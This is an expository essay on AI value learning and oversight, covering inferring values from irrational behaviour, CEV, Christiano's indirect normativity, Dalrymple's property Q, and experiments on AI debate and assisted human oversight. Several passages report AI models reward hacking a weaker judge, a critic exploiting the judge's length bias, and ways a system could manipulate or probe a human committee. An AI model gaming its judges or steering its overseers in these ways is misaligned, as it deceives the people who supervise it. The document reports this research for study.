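A system can't rule out the anti-rational story by preferring simpler explanations, even though the story seems absurdly contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a description. In any reasonable programming language, adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so the system can't use simplicity to distinguish R from −R. The simplest explanations include the indifferent one and another in which the resident wants exactly what she does at every moment, and so never makes a mistake.

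A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to include, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay and why the influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it would be longer and state this as a conjecture. The rest of the result does not depend on the conjecture, since the minus signs alone are enough to prevent simplicity from singling out the right explanation.

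Any neighbour would immediately reject the idea that the resident wanted her family to trip, and people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions don't come from observation alone, so developers would have to supply them. The theorem rules out inferring values with no assumptions but establishes little about how many would be enough, so it is less discouraging than it first sounds.

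Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in a post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version of the problem, the system has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what a person would do in any situation. The problem is still hard because a system meant to do better than the person needs a model of her mistakes.

### Learning the biases and weighing the values

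Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this work a promising first try. The method starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The anti-rational explanation is so far from this starting point that the method is unlikely to reach it. But the starting point is a normative assumption, and it seems safest for people whose mistakes are modest.

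A person's values may conflict even if we have a good model of her biases. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong sketches how an AI system could combine them into one reward function. For each statement the person might agree with, the system estimates a weight and how much the statement endorses or opposes a given reward. It then multiplies these two numbers and adds up the results across all the statements.

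One of Armstrong's examples is a man who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. With made-up numbers, suppose "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 0.6 and fully endorses slimness, while "I'm not worried about my weight" has a weight of 0.4 and fully opposes it. The total for slimness is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the second weight were 0.9, the total would be zero instead of −0.3, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

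The scheme is harder to apply when someone has no opinion yet. Armstrong imagines that the man hasn't thought about liposuction, and would come to oppose it after reading a description that began "lazy people can cheat by", but accept it after reading one that began "efficient people can optimise by". The system is supposed to consider only futures in which his views develop naturally, without undue influence. Armstrong says that the definition of these futures is vitally important and still missing. Without it, the scheme provides no way to determine which description of liposuction is fair, so the framing problem remains unsolved.

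Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, which mainly means avoiding outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. He accepts that the scheme involves arbitrary choices, though the person's own views about how to resolve conflicts could change some of them. He also notes that some people would reject any values an AI system computed for them, just because they dislike being told what they want.

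### Giving people more time and information

Developers can try to improve the process that produces verdicts instead of correcting the verdicts afterwards. Extra time and effort have a poor record, though they seem the obvious place to start. They didn't protect philosophers from framing and order effects, and Shi and colleagues found that people who took substantially longer to answer weren't consistently more accurate.

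Information can raise confidence without improving judgement. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, some with research guidance from the model and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. Similarly, if a resident trusts the robot, hearing the case against its plan may help mainly when the plan is bad.

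Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results. Part of its success probably came from people answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

### Debate between AI systems

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, partly because they hoped that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary human feedback because the judge hears only from the system it is judging.

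Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people as judges. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed had to choose between a statement that fitted this belief and one that contradicted it. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

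An experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. The table shows how often people chose the right answer before and after hearing the arguments.

| Experiment | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
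| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy in both experiments, while consultancy did not. In the 2026 experiment, however, the people who heard debates started below 50%, so they could have improved by guessing, and their final accuracy of 57.6% is only modestly better than chance. The COVID-19 result is more convincing on this point because its judges were already doing better than chance. It also shows that a one-sided argument can make judges much less accurate. When the consultant disagreed with people who held mainstream beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

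Voting after the debate was even more accurate. Carro and colleagues reanalysed their data by grouping people and weighting each vote by the voter's confidence, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the question in small groups after the debate did not improve accuracy, since people who did so were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

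AI judges gained less. When the judges were not told to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could have been due to chance. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven did not reliably improve final accuracy, as we would expect if the judges share a bias.

Discussion could even favour wrong answers. In panels of seven copies of one model, outvoted judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and gave them different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The experiment doesn't show whether mixing models or adding personas caused the difference.

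*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model solved coding or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate did better than consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so a household might get most of it by having a second system look for the worst flaw in the robot's plan.

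### Debate under optimisation

These experiments tested debaters that had not been trained to win against the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. This is the same problem the previous section described, but with arguments instead of plans.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate under this pressure at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the solver had no opponent, it soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

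In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45% of that gap, but it is more useful that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

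This worked only with a word limit on the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. The developers had to know about the judge's bias before they could correct for it with a limit of up to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining some objections properly.

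### When assistance hides the AI's mistakes

Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, is the use of AI to help people supervise AI. Debate is one form of it. Google DeepMind researchers studied a simpler form in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where people checked facts in AI outputs with an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but showing its verdicts, explanations and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Choosing between the AI's rating and a person's based on the AI's confidence also worked better than using either rating alone.

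Shi and colleagues tested whether this kind of help works more widely and got worse results. Without help, committees of three people answered 62.5% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet answered 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%, well above either alone.

One form of assistance showed people three possible answers with short reasons. The other had a model divide each question into parts and fill in the ones it was confident about.

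| Measure | Without help | With three possible answers | With the question in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Claude Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | Not compared |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | Not compared | 21.8% |

People with assistance corrected far fewer of the AI's errors but did better on questions it had answered correctly, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the first row could easily conclude that the second method had improved oversight.

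Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, the kind a household most needs somebody to reject, fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and 84.9% with the second. Although the three-answer method didn't show people which answer the model preferred, they still rarely picked the correct alternative when that answer was wrong. Shi and colleagues warn that the comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference.

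They also tried 260 ways of choosing automatically between the human answer and the AI's. Even the best policies averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two sources alone. The fact-checking result may therefore not carry over to tasks where a model's confidence poorly predicts whether it is right. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them any advice, which would at least keep their errors independent for averaging.

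### Predicting a committee or convening one

If a group with time and good advice gives the best verdicts, a system could try to predict what the group would decide instead of waiting for it to meet. Sophie Bridgers, one of the DeepMind researchers, discussed this with a commenter called Charlie under the forum post *Human-AI Complementarity*, which has the same title as the paper.

The post claimed that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. Bridgers explained that she meant an action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. She acknowledged that people don't always express their values well, and suggested improving the conditions under which they do so. For example, carefully chosen people could deliberate about a series of questions, and an AI system could turn their answers into a draft constitution. They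 could then criticise the draft, and the system could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier.

Charlie agreed that information about human values comes from people but doubted that anyone could make people an accurate source. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how the arguments were presented. Some might also regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human. He preferred that AI learn an idea of human values that holds up despite inconsistency and disagreement.

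He then argued that a committee is a physical system, which a capable enough AI could predict. Before an important decision, the AI could work out what the committee would say about a proposal after a given time and treat that as feedback. If the prediction were accurate, the committee wouldn't have to meet. Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a prediction inside the AI's own decision-making.

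Bridgers asked in reply how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. People would have to check them, and keep checking, because values change and a system might behave differently once it is in use. She added that her argument was mainly about training, evaluating and monitoring AI, not consulting people on every decision as it happens.

Occasional checks would catch frequent errors but could easily miss rare ones. If the predictions are wrong about one decision in 1,000, a real committee that reviews 100 random decisions has a 90% chance of finding no errors (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Prediction also makes it easier for a system to search for the committee's weaknesses, because the system can put thousands of proposals to a predicted committee but only a few to a real one.

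A real committee is more vulnerable in another way, because a system can influence its members between meetings. Prediction is probably good enough for small household decisions, since the residents can see the results and complain. The case for convening real people is stronger when nobody can reverse the decision, but the proposal they see shouldn't be one the system chose because it would win their approval.

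Whoever convenes a group also has to choose who is in it, what they should read first and how long they should talk. The same choices arise when a system predicts a committee's verdict, because the verdict depends on how the hypothetical meeting is set up.

### What makes a verdict a mistake

Researchers could measure whether debate helped because each question had a right answer, but there is no answer key for how much a tidy room is worth compared with an evening on the sofa. A debate can expose a false claim about how often people trip on stairs. Once the residents agree on the facts, though, calling one of their verdicts a mistake requires choosing a standard to judge it by.

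*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal analyses of debate that treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Their guarantees protect against dishonest debaters but not against mistaken people, because that definition rules out mistaken judgements. The paper instead assumes that people can make errors when they check a claim, so its guarantees depend on limits to how often they do. Those limits have to come from outside the theory, and measuring them requires cases where somebody already knows the right verdict.

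Letting people set the standard for their own mistakes works well for errors they readily recognise, as with Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles. But Armstrong and Mindermann list evidence that people's views about rationality are unstable too. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

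The resident who never tidies up would face this difficulty if the robot asked her whether her evening choice was a mistake. On Sunday morning she might say it was, and ask the robot to tidy every night that week. On Tuesday evening, with the children still playing and the robot reaching for their toys, she might say Sunday's instruction was the mistake. The developer can program the robot to follow either answer, but more data about her choices won't show which answer deserves more weight.

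## Coherent extrapolated volition compared with actual judgement

One way to choose between the resident's two instructions is to work out which she would stand by if she understood herself and her situation better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI system should do something like this for everyone alive. He had in mind a system powerful enough to remake the world, but a household example is enough to show how the proposal works.

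In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out what somebody would want under better conditions. For harder questions, the system would model Fred's mind and estimate how his opinions would change if he gained the missing knowledge, thought for a year or kept growing up for another fifty years.

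### The improved conditions

Four changes separate the hypothetical people from the real ones:

- **They know more.** The resident who let the robot leave the toy box on the stairs would refuse if she knew about her father's visit.
- **They think faster, or better.** Somebody might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
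- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it isn't part of his volition.
- **They have grown up farther together.** The system models how people would influence each other, and not what each would decide alone in a padded cell.

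People's volitions also determine which of their desires the system should count, and whether it should replace the whole procedure with another.

The third condition matters most for the resident who never tidies up. Sunday's instruction represents her better if she wishes she were more organised, and Tuesday's does if she wishes she could relax while her children play. If she wishes for both, the conditions don't determine which instruction represents her better.

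### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can be a poor guide. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best forecast is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would reject the banana if you had it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education first, and at a long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

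Several of the inconsistencies described earlier fit these terms. A judge who wavers between two kidney patients shows spread, and a resident with circular preferences shows muddle. Yudkowsky called the three quantities ad hoc, expected to replace them, and gave no formula for any of them.

A wish is coherent when many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and face no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. For example, if each member of the majority has a preference of strength 0.1 and each member of the minority has one of strength 0.9, the totals per 100 people are 6 and 9.

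Under coherent extrapolated volition, the system needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, especially when the wish is distant. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable and contradictory, the system should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down safely.

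He presents all this as a starting procedure, whose main task is to find out what procedure people would want instead. Two days after writing the essay, he changed his mind about the rules on coherence. He worried that requiring broad agreement for every change would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design, so he thought the rules might belong to a later stage.

### Whether animals count

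Suppose people disagree about whether a powerful AI system should let farmers keep pigs in small indoor pens. A shopper buys cheap pork because she thinks pigs barely notice the pens. A farmer thinks his livelihood matters more than a pig's comfort, and a vegetarian thinks the pens are cruel.

More knowledge could change the shopper's mind if she is wrong about what pigs feel. It may do little to change the mind of the farmer, who knows pigs better than she does. He says that pigs don't count because they can't reason, but he wouldn't say this about a baby, who can't reason either. If he thought faster, he would notice the conflict and could resolve it by giving pigs some weight or by finding a different reason to protect babies.

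The third condition would move people in opposite directions, because the shopper wishes she were kinder to animals and the farmer wishes he were less sentimental on slaughter day. Growing up together might bring their views closer, but the vegetarian could persuade the farmer or the farmer could persuade the shopper.

If nearly everyone ended up strongly opposed to the pens, the system could act to get rid of them. It might also do so if a fifth of people were firmly opposed and the rest cared only a little about cheap pork. If people could still end up on either side, it should keep both options open and wait for them to decide.

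Coherent extrapolated volition gives animals no say of their own. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that we might one day regard as crimes. Yet his procedure begins with the humans alive today and leaves them to decide, in extrapolated form, whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Animals therefore count only as far as people would come to care about them. He refused to write rights into the starting procedure because he expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten. That is a fair reason for caution, but starting with humans alone also takes a position on whose interests count at the beginning.

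### A formula with a person inside it

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) took a more mathematical approach. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right values instead of the values themselves. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes Christiano's construction in two steps. Somebody writes a mathematical model of one human brain, then specifies an environment in which the modelled brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI system's utility function is whatever the modelled person concludes.

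The definition can be exact even though nobody can calculate the answer. The blog post compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which specifies one number that no one could find by counting. The system only has to estimate how the centuries of reflection would end, not run them, just as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes.

Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version of the same idea:

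U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

A system that maximises the expected value of U can act before it knows the answer. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the person would eventually judge some old letters worthless. Throwing them out scores 1 if they are worthless and 0 if they matter, while keeping them scores 0.9 either way. Throwing them out has an expected score of 0.8, so the robot keeps them.

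This formula combines parts of Dalrymple's position with parts of the challenge to it, as does a specification that requires the probable approval of three thoughtful residents. Its wording is formal, since the brain model, the environment and the rule for reading off the answer would all be mathematics. But it contains nothing about injury, honesty or pigs, and all the values come from a person's judgement. A verifier can't confirm that a plan would please somebody after centuries of thought unless it can predict those thoughts.

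The formalism also makes some decisions about values look technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the modelled person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less generous and worse at thinking, but the capacity to suffer from it may be part of why they care about others who suffer. Somebody would also have to choose the person and how long they reflect. If the modelled person received messages from the AI system, the system could choose messages that made its goal easier to satisfy. To prevent this, the person would have to reflect without hearing from the system, and so without its help.

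Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

### Actual and hypothetical judges

The table compares these proposals with going by what people actually judge.

| | Direct reference to actual judgement | CEV | Christiano's 2012 formula |
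|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement | Real people, or a model trained on their verdicts | Everyone alive, in an improved form | One modelled person |
| When they judge | During training, or while the system acts | After hypothetical years of learning and growing up | After hypothetical centuries |
| Who works out the verdict | The judge | The AI system | The AI system |
| What happens to inconsistency | It stays in the verdicts unless developers correct it | It reduces a wish's influence | The person may resolve it while reflecting |
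| What a real person can check | The verdict itself | Short extrapolations | Short stretches of reflection |

The boundary between the first two columns is blurry. An approval-directed agent already relies on a hypothetical judgement, but its overseer could take the time to give a real one, just as a committee could meet to test a prediction of its verdict. By contrast, nobody can now test a prediction of what a resident would judge after living for another fifty years.

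Unlike the training methods described earlier, CEV also treats an even split or a muddled preference as a reason for the system to hold back. A reward model turns a nearly even split over two kidney patients into a slightly higher score for one of them, and a system that maximises the score will choose that patient every time. All three of the inconsistencies Dalrymple complains about are reasons to hold back under CEV, because wavering creates spread, sensitivity to wording is a form of muddle, and disagreement between people reduces coherence.

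Holding back when people's wishes don't cohere works well if the decision can wait. But a hospital with one kidney has to give it to somebody, and a household has to put its toys somewhere, so the designers still need a rule for such cases.

### No single way to improve a person

CEV is one of the ideal-adviser theories, which philosophers have debated for decades. They hold that what is good for you is what a better-informed version of you would want for you. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm recommended these theories to people working on machine ethics.

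A common objection is that there are many ways to improve a person, which lead to different conclusions. A year of work in a slaughterhouse might dull someone's sympathy for pigs, while a year of looking after a rescued pig might sharpen it. Both years provide relevant experience. If there were an independent truth about how much pigs matter, we could use it to judge which change was learning and which was distortion. But if the idealised verdict is what makes something valuable, as some of these theories claim, we can't use that value to decide which idealisation was right.

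The order in which people encounter information also matters. In Armstrong's example, whether someone comes to approve of liposuction depends on which description of it he reads first, and the same could be true of almost any unfamiliar question. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, which discusses a related proposal, accepts that any simulation has to place the brain in some particular circumstances, and that these will influence it.

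More reflection doesn't necessarily cancel a small difference at the start. Let x be the weight someone gives to a pig's suffering, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each round of reflection changes it to

3x² − 2x³.

This formula is made up, but it describes someone whose leanings grow stronger as they think. If x is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, reflection doesn't change it.

| Rounds of reflection | Starting at 0.45 | Starting at 0.55 |
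|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Two people can reach opposite views that further reflection won't change. Watching one documentary on the first morning of reflection could have led one of them to the other's conclusion. A stable conclusion may therefore depend mostly on where the person started.

Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of problem is to let people's volitions determine the method. The system starts with a reasonable procedure, uses it to work out which procedure people would prefer, then repeats this with the new one. He recognised that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones and was willing to accept whichever resulted, as long as it gave people a good place to live. This addresses a programmer's worry about making a small mistake, but not the conflict between a farmer and a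 vegetarian who would each do better under a different starting procedure.

CEV has a better answer to path dependence. A system could simulate many orders of experience and treat differences between the results as spread. If the documentary decides the outcome, the system would treat the person's volition on pigs as unpredictable and hold back. Somebody still has to choose which paths to simulate, but some conclusions may be the same on almost all of them. For example, few sequences of books and conversations would probably lead the resident to want the robot to hurt her children.

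### What full information does to a person

Other critics doubt that the idea of a fully informed adviser makes sense. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that the adviser would need to know, among other things, what different lives are like from the inside, and that one person may be unable to hold all of that knowledge. Someone who has lived in a dozen cities can't also know what life is like for a villager who has never imagined living anywhere else. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how she can compare them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that gaining so much information could change someone's character so deeply that the original person would have no clear reason to accept the new one's verdict.

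Yudkowsky anticipated part of this with his idea of distance, under which hypothetical selves whom we can't understand have little power to steer us but can still warn us. A system doesn't need full information to find Fred's diamond. *Indirect decision theory* relies on Christiano's point that whoever judges actions needs to know only what the system knows.

A resident who has thought for one more week is still recognisably herself, but she keeps most of her present confusions. Extrapolating further might remove more of her mistakes, but it also gives her less reason to regard the result as hers.

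Some people would also refuse the process. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI* thought that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on competition for status, and worried that this competition makes many people want to protect their views from further reflection. For example, a religious believer might want to keep her faith whatever she learned. CEV is supposed to give people more knowledge and also to extrapolate them as they wish, and her wish would make those two instructions conflict.

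### If people never agree

Yudkowsky expected people to agree more under improved conditions, because many disagreements come from factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because hostile groups want opposite things, while kind wishes reinforce each other. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, for example, both wanted good things for everyone.

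Others expect people's values to diverge as they are extrapolated. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about a mathematical game. Both are human, but learning and a different society have given them very different wants. A participant in another discussion, *CEV*, argues that people differ most in their wishes to be better people, so coherence gets harder the further a system extrapolates. Most people would move a toddler away from a hot stove, but their visions of the ideal society have far less in common. One suggestion in that discussion is to find what people agree on first and extrapolate only that. This would give the system more agreement to start from, but it could also preserve a prejudice that almost everyone shares today.

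Nobody has tested either prediction for nearly long enough. The surveys of disagreement described earlier measured opinions at one point in time, and debates or discussions in experiments last minutes or hours.

Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, in which case the system should fail safely instead of forcing an answer. He would allow a limited search for a version that produces coherence, for instance by varying how far to extrapolate and trying two orders of operation. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for extrapolating a selected group instead of everyone. A smaller group may agree more easily, but whoever selects it can largely determine what it agrees on. Yudkowsky said that programmers who use their own criteria to pick out the wise and kind are taking over the world by proxy.

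Agreement wouldn't guarantee a good result either. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, partly because some people are sociopaths or sadists. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity is selfish and votes to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He says his design doesn't rule out either outcome. He thinks any built-in safeguard would replace humanity's decision with the programmers', so he relies on people being better than that and on somebody who can refuse to switch the system on.

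### Checking the answer

The Last Judge is a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. This restriction is meant to keep the judge from choosing the future in detail. For the same reason, Yudkowsky suggests that programmers get about three attempts at a design. Picking one of three results gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence, while picking one of 16 would give them 4 bits.

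The Last Judge's verdict is weak evidence of whether the extrapolation worked. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. A present-day judge could likewise be horrified by either moral progress or a broken extrapolation. If the judge approves, the future may be good, or the system may have made the same mistakes as the judge.

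Developers could test short extrapolations more directly. Suppose the system predicts that the farmer would oppose small pens after a week of reading about pigs. Developers could give a real farmer the books and a week off, then ask him what he thinks of small pens. Repeated success would be good evidence that the system can predict a week of reflection, but small errors could build up over longer periods. If the system predicts each year of someone's development correctly 99% of the time, and never recovers from an error, it has a 61% chance of being right after 50 years (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

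The farmer can also object to a prediction about himself, but the system can always answer that he would agree if he knew more. Yudkowsky saw the danger of people using this argument on each other. He writes that if Fred has heard the case and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, and nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI system might need different rules because it could extrapolate more reliably and wouldn't share the human tendency to interfere in other people's lives. The argument for letting an AI system overrule Fred therefore depends on evidence that the system has those advantages.

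### Which traits count as bugs

Idealisation clearly removes some mistakes. Fred would choose box B, and people would avoid the worse combination of Tversky and Kahneman's gambles. Almost everyone accepts such corrections when they hear them, so a system that anticipates them imposes little on people.

Somebody has to decide which features of human judgement the improved person loses. CEV's four conditions include more knowledge and faster thinking, but not deeper feeling. They would probably weaken snap judgements, which some people value. A vegetarian may see a farmer's detachment from his animals as a defect that he would outgrow, and the farmer may think the same about her sympathy for them.

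Yudkowsky tries to avoid making this choice by leaving it to the people concerned. Their wishes about themselves are a sensible place to look, but those wishes can waver and depend on how a question is worded, as much as any other verdict. On Sunday the resident wants to be organised, and by Tuesday she wants to be relaxed. Before the system can get an answer from her, a programmer has to write a rule for which wish to extrapolate first. Yudkowsky concedes the general point when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

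Direct reference requires similar choices, such as whom to ask and how long to let them think. But a household can see the results of its choices and revise those choices, while the effects of a rule inside a fifty-year extrapolation are much harder to trace. People could instead do the long reflection themselves, while AI systems only kept them safe and informed. The farmer and the vegetarian would then have to actually argue about the pens, with the pigs kept in them until the argument ended.

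## A limited formal property in place of a full account of values

An AI system that only kept people safe while they argued about the pens would need a standard of safety, but it could do without an answer about the pigs. Dalrymple wanted property Q to serve as a standard of this kind. Q is a condition on courses of events in a world model, and Dalrymple placed it between a much stronger condition and a much weaker one:

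all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

The arrows mean "implies", so any future that fulfils everything people's extrapolated volition would endorse must also satisfy Q, and any future that satisfies Q must leave at least some people alive. Dalrymple described the space between the two outer conditions as a "vast moral gulf", so Q could leave many moral questions open and still lie between them.

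A mistake about the second arrow could be fatal, because Q would then permit extinction, while a mistake about the first would rule out some good options. For example, a rule that nobody may ever lose resources would forbid taxing the rich to feed the hungry, which extrapolated humanity might well endorse. Nobody can prove the first arrow, because nobody can calculate CEV, but people could relax a rule that was too strict once they noticed what it prevented.

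Q also avoids some of the inconsistency that Dalrymple complained about, because it relies on easier judgements. People rarely wavered over the easy kidney cases, and few would waver over whether a robot may kill the family. But someone still has to turn these verdicts into numbers.

### Features with a ceiling

Dalrymple's claim that people can write down such a property is the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.) It holds that there is a set of features with these characteristics:

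- People can understand them.
- Each one gives a trajectory, meaning a finite course of events in the world model, a score of at most 0.
- If all the scores are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to escape extinction and comparable disasters.
- Technology within reach of present science can, with high probability, bring all the scores to 0.

Kolly and Segerie's 2023 explanation of the plan, which Dalrymple proofread, reports his analogy with loud music. You can be confident that your hearing is safe below 80 decibels even if you know nothing about music. The corresponding feature could be 80 minus the peak level in decibels, capped at 0. A concert that peaks at 95 decibels scores −15, while one that peaks at 78 scores 0, the same as silence. The feature protects people's hearing and leaves the choice of music to them.

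Dalrymple also wanted Q to secure a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. A toy version measures the largest shortfall of anyone's resources below their earlier level. Suppose Maya starts with 100 units, Tom with 50 and Lena with 20. The feature is

f = min(0, Maya − 100, Tom − 50, Lena − 20),

where each name stands for what that person has afterwards.

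| Plan | Maya | Tom | Lena | Total | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 50 | 20 | 170 | 0 |
| Growth that leaves Lena worse off | 500 | 55 | 18 | 573 | −2 |
| The same growth, with Lena compensated | 490 | 55 | 28 | 573 | 0 |
| Riches for all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

A system that maximised the total would choose the second plan over the first. Under the feature, the second plan fails because Maya's gain of 400 units can't make up for Lena's loss of two. No option scores higher under the feature than leaving things as they are.

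Even this formula would fail if it counted only people alive at the end, because a plan that killed all three would leave nobody with a shortfall and score 0. The designers would also have to decide how to treat losses the system didn't cause. Suppose illness would have reduced Lena to 12 units anyway, and the plan leaves her with 18. She has lost two units since the start but is six units better off than without the plan. Dalrymple wrote in a 2022 post that, for an initial period, the features should score only the difference the system's own actions make. That would let this plan pass, but it requires a world model that can predict what would have happened otherwise.

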